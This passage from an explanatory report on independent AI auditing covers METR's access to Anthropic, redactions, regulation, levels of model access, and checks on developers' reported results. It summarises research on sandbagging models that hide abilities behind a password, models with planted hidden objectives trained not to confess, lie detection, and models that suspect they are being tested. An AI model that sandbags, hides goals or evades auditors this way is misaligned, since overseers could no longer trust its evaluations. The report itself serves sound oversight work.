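Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also set out what the company expects of evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's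 offices on company equipment.

The first major result came on November 5, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which judged how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose the fact of the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

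The redactions do not weaken the evidence for METR, which saw the redacted material, but outside readers have only METR's judgement. They are in much the same position as an auditor listening to a staff member, except that METR does not work for the developer. The criticisms about tokens, grants and friendships matter more because readers cannot check the evidence themselves. METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different evaluator might have read it differently.

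The access still produced something that no outsider could have found. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August put the speedup from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but it would have left readers with a lower number in mind.

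By contrast, METR reported after its spring pilot that none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. OpenAI also had redaction rights in the Hugging Face investigation. The auditor's account of what was cut is therefore a much better guide to how much a reader has lost than whether the company could redact.

The dispute reached the British Parliament on November 27, when Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 to hand over the unredacted version. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR’s work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a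 confidential copy by December 11.

Byrne's second request is harder to refuse on Anthropic's stated grounds, because competitors would not see a confidential copy if the committee could keep it secret. A second evaluator with the same access could also provide a check. In its letter, the forum asks companies to embed several evaluation organisations and let them disclose where their conclusions differ. METR's assessment is a good example of why this would help, since readers would have much better grounds for believing a conclusion that two evaluators had reached separately from the same redacted material.

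### Disclosing the terms

Readers can only allow for restrictions they know about. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed that every evaluation report include a short, standard account of the circumstances of the evaluation. They found that most existing reports left out important facts, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest and what access they had. A card for METR's November assessment, using their six headings, might look like this:

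| Heading | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Auditor identity | A nonprofit that refuses cash from AI companies, accepts tokens, and has staff with social ties to them |
| Scope | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research |
| Methodology | Evidence from inside the company, interpreted by METR's staff with substantial uncertainty |
| Resource access | Internal data and documents |
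| Process integrity | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Review mechanisms | Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Readers can compare the terms reported on the card with this minimum. Both the card and the standard depend on honest reporting, and neither can fix bad terms. Evaluators set the minimum themselves, so anyone persuaded by Bak-Coleman's criticism will want somebody else to set it.

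### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but allows them to do so internally. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, also agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they looked for evaluators early and could not find any. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

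Under Article 92 of the Act, the European Commission's AI Office can also test a model itself when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks on a European scale. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This changes nearly every term discussed above, because the developer does not choose the tester or set the questions, and cannot end the work when it dislikes the direction.

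American states have mostly relied on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law allows them to have used none. Developers may redact trade secrets from these documents, but they must describe the nature of each redaction, justify it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Evaluators could reasonably ask for the same rule in their own contracts, since it preserves the evidence for anyone who later gains the right to see it.

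New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, but not an outside audit. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. With a yearly audit, developers could no longer skip outside scrutiny, but the audit's value will still depend on how the auditors are paid and what they may publish. California may follow. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported in October that the state wants mandatory AI audits and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

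At the federal level, the duties are still promises and proposals. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require outside evaluators to be embedded in the development of frontier models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators alone cannot change how companies behave. Bogen wants rules that force companies to fix what evaluators find, and a channel for reporting failed safety checks to outsiders who need to know.

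## What black-box, grey-box and white-box access let an auditor establish

The EU's Code of Practice does not define "appropriate" access, and no single definition would suit every audit. An auditor who can only send prompts to a model can show that it does something dangerous, but would need much more than that to show that it cannot.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than prompt a model. As far as Casper and colleagues could tell from public information, companies had given outside auditors of closed models little beyond black-box access. They wanted auditors to see the model's internals too, and to have "outside-the-box access", meaning information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls black-box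 access the necessary minimum, because it gives concrete evidence about the system under audit and lets auditors choose new inputs. These positions are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary for every audit and still be insufficient for some claims.

### Black-box access

Black-box access, which sometimes includes the model's reasoning, is enough for an auditor to run benchmarks, write attacks by hand, and use software to search for prompts that make the model misbehave. The auditor can also develop an attack on an open-weight model and try it on the closed one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

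With enough prompts, the auditor can estimate a rate, such as how often the model refuses a defined type of request. But no number of clean results proves that a bad behaviour is absent. Suppose a model misbehaves only on a rare kind of input that makes up one in 10,000 of the auditor's prompts. The chance that *n* prompts all miss it is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. That is about 90% for 1,000 prompts and 37% for 10,000, and the auditor needs about 30,000 prompts to bring it down to 5%.

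*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that when a test set will probably include the rare input about once or not at all, no scoring method can reduce the error in the auditor's estimate of the model's risk below a certain floor. Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers does not remove the floor. If somebody has hidden the trigger behind a cryptographic function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, an auditor with realistic computing power cannot tell the safe model from the unsafe one. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how many real models are like this. A milder form of the problem is common, though, because users put models in situations that testers barely sampled.

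When a request fails, an auditor with black-box access may also be unable to tell whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it. A developer can fix this without revealing any internals by letting the auditor switch the filters off and use a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts both as black-box access. Two black-box audits can therefore differ a great deal, and a report that describes the access only as "black-box" omits whether the auditor had either of these options.

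### Grey-box access

Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word it wrote. An auditor can use them to read the probability of a short, specified answer almost directly. Without them, the auditor has to sample thousands of responses to find that the model gives an answer once in 10,000 tries, which produces a less precise estimate and is hardest to do when time is short.

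Fine-tuning is the more valuable addition for claims about dangerous abilities. Safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it, and a small number of new training examples can bring it back. Taylor, Black and colleagues tested how much fine-tuning helps when a model deliberately underperforms in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest but had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the underperformers.

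The second team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and run probes, which are small classifiers trained to read something from a model's activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, wrongly flagging all three honest models as underperforming and missing one of the two underperformers. It then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought both underperforming models up to their full ability. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes improved the honest models.

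This result is better than the score suggests for an auditor judging a claim about ability, who needs to know what the model can do but often doesn't need to know whether it was hiding anything. However, training on other tasks did not work, so the auditor needs a correct example of the task being tested, which may be hard or dangerous to produce for something like a weapons test. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model locked with a password may reveal its abilities more easily than one that hides them for its own reasons.

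An auditor with grey-box access can support a claim such as "fine-tuning on worked examples did not bring this model above the threshold", but cannot say why the model behaves as it does.

### White-box access

With white-box access, the auditor can use gradients to find the changes to a prompt that are most likely to produce a bad answer, which is much more efficient than guessing. The auditor can also change the activations directly, and this can expose a failure that no known prompt triggers.

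White-box access also lets an auditor gather evidence that a behaviour is absent, of a kind that prompting cannot provide. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model panders to its users' politics. With outputs alone, the auditor can only collect examples and check them for pandering. With the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to tell whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, though the strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly the auditor tried to train one that works.

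An auditor with access to a model's internals can also find things the model does not write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns activations into readable text. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards both for accurate rebuilding. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested 16% of the time. Claude never said so, and an auditor with only the transcripts could have missed this. The figure was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% in real conversations.

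Natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in text, sometimes invent details, and nobody can directly check their account of whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) checked it indirectly in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by rewriting test prompts to be more realistic. Signs of suspicion then became less frequent, as they should if the tool works.

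White-box access does not support guarantees either. Researchers have thoroughly explained how networks perform some simple tasks, but not how a whole frontier model works. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on closed models, so most of the evidence for these methods comes from open models or from the developers themselves.

### Information and time

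Even full access to the model does not let an auditor test some claims about the developer's work. If a developer says that it removed a dangerous subject from the training data, the auditor needs to search the data or at least see how the filter worked. Dataset audits can find things that others have missed, such as the child-abuse material that researchers found in widely used training datasets.

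Charnock and colleagues divide the information useful to an auditor into training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safeguards. Deployment settings include the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. An auditor who has read it can tell whether the model failed to answer because it lacked the knowledge or because its instructions forbade the subject. Internal test results range from a yes-or-no statement to complete transcripts. OpenAI once gave METR a minimal statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Full transcripts would let an auditor judge whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. A developer's fine-tuning code is also useful because its settings can take weeks or months to get right.

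Time limits what an auditor can do with this access. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build a harness for them or rerun failed ones, and tend to find only obvious weaknesses. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. A longer evaluation causes more delay, and the developer may keep changing the model while the auditor works on an older version.

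### Three levels of access and the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three Access Levels, which they match to three standards in the Code. The Access Levels describe what the auditor receives, whereas the AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence a whole audit supports.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
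|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with the model's reasoning, helpful-only versions, versions from during training, and filters the auditor can switch off | System prompt, subjects included in and excluded from training, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, unfiltered fine-tuning, and the filters' responses | Adds deployment settings and a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" | Releases with a significant jump in ability |
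| AL3 | Adds all activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the auditor defines, and direct access to the filters | Adds the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, and staff access rules | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" | Very large jumps, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The researchers matched the access levels to the Code using their own interpretation, and they accept that others may interpret it differently. They treat AL1 as the minimum for complying with the Code, but it requires much more than the week of access that Sonnet 4.5's evaluators got. They think companies could provide AL2 now with little added security risk.

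As with the assurance levels, it is safer to report the parts separately. The boundary between AL2 and AL3 also matters because activations are important for some audits. Charnock and colleagues include some activations in their definition of grey-box access but not in their list for AL2.

### How much access three audit tasks needed

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what an auditor gains from extra access. Cen also co-wrote the 2024 argument for black-box access as a minimum. In their experiments, a small neural network, called a probe, stood in for the auditor and learned to give a verdict from whatever the auditor could see. They varied how much of the target model the probe had access to, how many queries it had, and how many parameters it had, and ran every combination 64 times.

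Access started with the model's final answer, then included the raw score or word probabilities behind it. It then expanded to the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one closest to the output.

The measure of success was the average error of an estimate for the first task and AUROC for the other two. AUROC here is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

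| Task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with probes of 10,000 parameters or more | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detect a substituted answer | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rises from 0.50 to roughly 0.7 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps, except for the smallest probes |
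| Detect a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first hidden layer adds 0.13, and each later one 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | A probe 25 times larger adds at most 0.035 |

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to the model's internals barely helped auditors estimate it because the gap is calculated from outputs, and an auditor with enough outputs can estimate both averages. A developer that allowed unlimited queries but hid the internals would have withheld very little useful information for this task.

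In the second task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's answer to a different one. To make the substitution hard to spot, Goyal and colleagues chose a very similar input on which the model was about equally confident but gave the opposite answer. A probe that saw only the answers scored about 0.50 however many queries it had, because a yes or no contains no sign of the question that produced it. Access to the model's raw score raised the probe's result by 0.08 on average, and access to the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer, which is closest to the input and retains the most information about it, added another 0.05. Detecting the substitution therefore required access to more than the answers, but an average of roughly 0.7 would still leave an auditor with many wrong verdicts.

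The lie detection task used real language models. In the training examples, the model judged whether a statement was true, and sometimes its instructions told it to deceive. Goyal and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model otherwise got the question right. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, the probe's AUROC was 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, it was 0.98, or 0.92 with only 100 transcripts. So a developer could give an auditor nearly all the benefit by sharing a single layer.

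That held for three of the four models. On the fourth, Mistral's, the deeper layers kept helping, and more transcripts could make up for missing layers. Results from the reply text alone also varied, from 0.78 on Mistral's model to 0.91 on Google's Gemma. A rule about access based on one model could therefore be wrong for another.

The probes did much worse on lies they had not trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to about 0.67. In one new setting, where models gave different answers under pressure than in neutral conditions, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts often made the results on new lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie. Auditors are usually looking for lies the model was not told to tell, so a high score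 on instructed lies is weak evidence that the detector will work for them.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another. Charnock and colleagues had written that the different kinds of access do not appear to be substitutes, and gave hidden triggers as a case where even the full training data would not make up for a lack of access to the model's internals. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because more queries can replace access only if the outputs contain the information the auditor needs, which the bare answers in the second task did not.

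The experiments have limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five numbers as input, and the researchers knew the right answer for every training example, which a real auditor seldom does. Their charts also show the best of the 64 runs at each setting, so an auditor with one attempt should expect worse results.

### Finding a hidden objective

The best-known test of how access affects human auditors is a 2025 game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which was limited to an API, did not.

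The API team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game cannot separate their effects. Anthropic later said that the interpretability tools in its earlier experiments had worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. A developer could share that data without revealing the model's internals.

In May 2026, Anthropic repeated the game with an automated auditor that had no access to the training data. The target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had a hidden motivation that made it do dozens of strange things, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. With a tool that turns activations into text, the auditor found the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without that tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Access to a model's internals can therefore be enough to find a hidden motivation without training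 data, but in most attempts it was not.

A larger experiment gave a contrary result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses. It found the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best black-box tool, which outperformed every white-box tool. On the models easiest to audit, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, white-box tools did slightly worse than ordinary chat.

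The successful tools changed how the agent prompted the model. They forced the first words of its reply, made it continue raw text outside any conversation, or had it write the user's next message, while a second AI model supplied many varied prompts. One target model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When it had to write the user's message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find that behaviour. An ordinary chat window does not offer these functions, so an auditor should ask for them by name even when the agreement promises black-box access.

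These results do not show that internals are useless. The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and often failed to use good evidence when a tool gave it some. The experiment also did not include Anthropic's text-producing tool, which came out three months later. In all these games, including the one with human teams, the researchers planted the behaviours themselves, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that succeeds on planted behaviours would also succeed on natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the narrow training used to plant behaviours may leave traces that make the models easier to audit.

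### The intellectual-property objection and secure access

Deeper access adds to companies' worry about trade secrets. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a closed model's size and architecture. But even ordinary API access lets outsiders extract some training data or train an imitation of the model, so the worry should be judged by how much risk each further level of access adds.

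Letting an auditor fine-tune a model seems to add little risk to trade secrets, because OpenAI has sold fine-tuning to ordinary customers through its API. The sensitive part of AL2 is lifting the limits on what the auditor may train the model to do. The risk to trade secrets is highest when an auditor holds a copy of the weights, which is rarely necessary.

Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal ways to give auditors deep access. In one technical approach, which they call "de facto white-box" access, the developer runs the auditor's analysis on its own servers and returns the results. The auditor can then study activations and gradients without receiving the weights. The auditor can also write the tests on a mock model before the developer runs them on the real one. These systems need careful design because some combinations of results would let an auditor reconstruct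 the weights, so they suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. Brundage and colleagues add that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive for the auditor to see, although the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

The physical option is a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites in person. Tlaie and Farrell, in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (March 2025), preferred on-site evaluation but considered it unfeasible for the time being. By autumn 2026, METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices. Legal safeguards include confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues add routine measures from other industries, such as accounts that expire and logs of every file an evaluator opens.

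Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own staff may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire from one another. This is a good answer to the claim that no outsider can be trusted with a model's internals, but it doesn't settle who may publish what.

### Choosing access for a claim

An auditor should start with the exact claim, ask what evidence would show it to be false, and request the least access that could produce that evidence. A limited request exposes fewer secrets and is harder to refuse. The table gives a starting point for common claims.

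| Claim | Least access that can test it |
|---|---|
| The model can do a task | Black-box access, since one success is enough |
| The model treats two groups alike | Black-box access with many queries |
| The model cannot do a dangerous task | A helpful-only version, fine-tuning on examples of the task, and time to try again |
| These answers came from these inputs | Activations, including the layer closest to the input |
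| The training data excluded a subject | Searches of the training data, or records of how the developer filtered it |
| The model has no hidden objective | Training data, activations and flexible prompting, and even these give only partial evidence |

Finally, the auditor compares the access the developer granted with the access needed to test the claim. Any evidence the auditor needed and could not get is a scope limitation, and the conclusion has to reflect it. For example, to test OpenAI's claim that Astra does not reach the High threshold for self-improvement, an auditor would want to fine-tune Astra on examples of similar research tasks and rerun OpenAI's tests with more time. If OpenAI allowed only prompts, the auditor could write: "Astra stayed below the threshold in our tests. We could not fine-tune it, so we do not know whether training would raise it above the threshold."

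## Testing a developer's reported results for completeness and accuracy

Even auditors with extensive access for their own tests will usually want to use some of the developer's reported results. To rely on Astra's 78.05% on the 41 bugs, an auditor has to check whether the figure matches the runs behind it (accuracy) and whether OpenAI left out results from other runs of the same test (completeness).

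Under paragraph .10 of the PCAOB's AS 1105, the auditor can test either the figures or the controls over them, and must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit. Auditors of AI systems tend to forget this last requirement, which even an accurate figure can fail.

### Testing the figures or testing the controls

The auditor tests the figures by redoing some of the developer's work from the raw records, and tests the controls by checking the routines meant to keep the figures accurate. For example, a developer might log every test run automatically, use a program to generate the numbers in its system card from that log, and require a second person to approve any excluded run. The auditor could start a harmless test run and see whether it appears in the log, then check whether a sample of past exclusions was approved before anyone had seen the scores.

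For a single system card, testing the figures is usually better than testing the developer's controls, because there are few figures and the records behind them are computer files. Testing controls makes sense when a developer evaluates a new version every few days and nobody could recheck every score. Even then, the auditor should check the two or three most important figures, because controls work better against mistakes than against a manager who can override them.

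Paragraph .10A applies to information that the company received from outside, such as SecureBio's results in the Astra card. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) allows auditors to skip separate testing when there is no more than a remote possibility that someone modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable. In the PCAOB staff's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025), small supplier invoices that a company stores exactly as they arrived need no separate test. But if the company's software converts a bank's payment data into another format, the auditor compares a sample with the bank statements or tests the controls over the conversion. If an employee types tax rates into a company system, the auditor can look up the same rates on the tax authorities'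 websites.

An outside tester's result in a system card is most like the tax rates, because the developer has retyped or summarised it and the original exists elsewhere. The auditor can compare the card with the tester's own report, including any caveats the developer shortened. The "remote possibility" exception will seldom apply, because developers edit these passages and important claims depend on them.

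### Getting a list of every run

A completeness test needs a list of evaluation runs that the reporting team did not compile. The team's own list will contain the runs it remembers or chose to keep, so comparing that list with the report shows only whether the team is consistent.

A developer has better lists of its computing work in other records. The job scheduler, the software that assigns work to the company's machines, normally records each job's owner, start time and launch command. The finance department has billing records showing how much computing each team used. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud company can send the bill directly to the auditor, which is the closest equivalent in AI to a bank confirming a cash balance.

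The raw list will include training jobs, crashed runs, and trial runs on five tasks to check the setup. It will also lack some tests, because an engineer can run a benchmark from a laptop through the company's own API. The auditor should therefore also ask for the API usage of the evaluation team's accounts. A developer can have good reasons to leave a crashed run out of its average, but the auditor asks who decided to leave it out and whether that person had already seen the score.

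An auditor can use billing records to check roughly whether the list of runs is complete. Suppose the evaluation team's account was charged for 10,000 hours of computing, the listed runs add up to 9,400 hours, and one full run of the benchmark takes 50 hours. The remaining 600 hours are enough for 12 unlisted runs. They may also be idle time or something else, so the auditor can ask the developer what they were used for.

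Some developers will refuse to share these records. Charnock and colleagues recommend that on-site evaluators get the same access to infrastructure and documents as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that developers explain any refusal. The Hugging Face investigators lacked such access, so an auditor should settle access in the agreement. Without an independent list, an auditor can still check the accuracy of the reported scores, but must record completeness as a scope limitation.

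### Tracing in both directions

To find omissions, the auditor picks runs from the list and checks that the developer either included each one in a published score or disclosed that it excluded the run and why. To find errors, the auditor traces a number in the report back to the raw transcripts. This second test cannot find runs the report leaves out, just as checking the entries on a company's list of debts to its suppliers cannot find debts missing from the list.

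Suppose the auditor draws 60 runs at random from the list and finds all 60 in the report. If the developer had omitted a share *p* of its runs, the chance of finding all 60 would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the developer omitted no more than about 4.9% of its runs. If the auditor had found only 59 of the 60, the limit would have been about 7.7%.

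On a list of 1,000 runs, 4.9% is 49 runs, which is a lot to leave unexplained. If the developer had hidden only the one run in which the model did something alarming, a sample of 60 would have had only a 6% chance of including it. Financial auditors sample because checking every invoice by hand takes too long. The PCAOB gives full examination as an option where an auditor can automate the procedure effectively, and matching a list of runs to a list of results is easy to automate. The auditor should therefore match every run, and sample only where a person has to read the material.

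An auditor can also work back from a reported result to the records behind it. Suppose a system card reports a 34.0% pass rate on 500 tasks. The auditor gets the file of individual results and checks that it contains 500 different tasks and 170 passes. The auditor then opens the transcripts for a sample of the tasks and checks that the model version, date, tools and time limit match the card. This assumes that nobody has altered the transcripts, which needs separate tests.

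The table matches the main ways in which reported results mislead with the steps that catch them.

| What the developer did | Step that catches it | What that step can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the best or worst of several runs | Count that test's runs on the list | Runs outside the job system |
| Left out a model variant | Group the list by model version | Variants that nobody tested |
| Graded answers wrongly | Regrade a sample of transcripts | Rare kinds of answer that are not in the sample |
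| Dropped items from the test | Recalculate the score on the full set of items | Items that someone removed before the first run |
| Moved a threshold or changed the test format | Compare dated plans with the date of the first run | Changes that nobody wrote down |
| Used the wrong harness settings | Compare the settings in the transcripts with the report, then rerun | The same mistake in the rerun |

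### Recalculating and regrading

Recalculation is only simple when the auditor knows the developer's rule for turning runs into one number. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents make programs run faster, gives results for eight agents that attempted every task three times, and reports the attempt with the middle reward for each task. For the agent Hy3, this rule gives a score of 9.76%, which is below the scores for all three separate rounds (11.16%, 12.05% and 12.17%). For GLM-5.2, it gives 19.92%, although the average of the three rounds was 17.81%. This is legitimate because the rule is stated and is the same for every agent, but an auditor who averaged the rounds would get different numbers for all eight and might suspect a problem.

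A score can depend heavily on how many attempts a model gets at each task and how many must succeed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one harness, a model called DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. If a task counts as solved when at least one of five attempts succeeds, the figure is 52.9%, and if all five must succeed, it is 15.5%. All three figures are accurate, but they measure different things. To check a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, an auditor should usually want the rate at which at least one of several attempts succeeds, since an attacker can keep trying.

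Dropping tasks from a test can move a score across a threshold even if the developer reports nothing false. Suppose a model solves 20 of 50 dangerous tasks, or 40%, and the threshold is 35%. The developer then removes five of the solved tasks as faulty, leaving 15 of 45, or 33.3%. The five tasks may really have been faulty. The auditor recalculates the score on all 50 tasks, asks when the developer found the faults, and checks whether anyone looked for similar faults in the tasks the model failed. People tend to look harder at results that surprise or worry them, and searching for faults mainly in the solved tasks can bias the score even if every exclusion is right.

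Regrading catches errors in marking. For a claim of low ability, the auditor should draw most of the sample from answers the developer marked as failures. Suppose a test has 500 answers, and the developer's grader, which may be another AI model, passed 100 of them, giving a score of 20%. The auditor regrades 100 of the 400 failures without seeing the grader's reasons and finds that 5 were correct. If the same share holds for all 400, about 20 more answers were correct and the score should be 24%. With only 100 regraded answers, the range is wide, from about 21% to 29%, so the auditor would have to regrade more failures if the threshold were 25%.

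### Settings that published reports leave out

An auditor working from public documents alone seldom has enough information to rerun a developer's tests. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered more than 100,000 reported results and checked whether each came with the basic settings needed to run the test again. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. For tests in which a model acts over many steps, every result lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers supplied none.

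The collection draws on leaderboards and converted data files, so it may miss settings that a developer reported only in the prose of a system card. These omissions would undermine the finding only if they accounted for most of the gap, and an auditor can check any given card for the settings.

Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. This makes it easy for a developer to publish only the benchmarks on which its model does well, a problem that *GardenBench* (2026), which proposes a small daily test of language models, also describes. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. But the rate was 7.2% across the broader set of all pairs with more than one reporter. Reuel and colleagues' test for disagreement ignores random variation, so some of the differences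 may be due to chance.

Standards for reporting can help an auditor decide what to request. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, each of which a developer can satisfy fully, partly or not at all. The criteria include the exact model version, the number of test items and runs, the average and highest scores, the active safety measures, and any results under other conditions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard existed. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly. No report gave full details of elicitation, an example question, or the results that would have disproved its conclusion.

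Staufer and colleagues, who proposed audit cards, had found something similar in 20 reports by developers and outside testers from 2023 to 2025. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was tested but only 0.35 for describing the testers' access and resources. Both studies graded only what the reports disclose. A developer that ran a test ten times but reported one run would get credit for stating the number, and a grader would need the job list to discover that it was false.

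### The best of several runs

An AI model can answer the same question differently each time, so its benchmark score varies slightly between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation in 12 setups, which combined three models, two harnesses and two temperatures (a setting for how randomly the model picks its words). Across ten identical runs of each setup, the gap between the best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. Setting the temperature to zero, which should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly, did not remove the variation.

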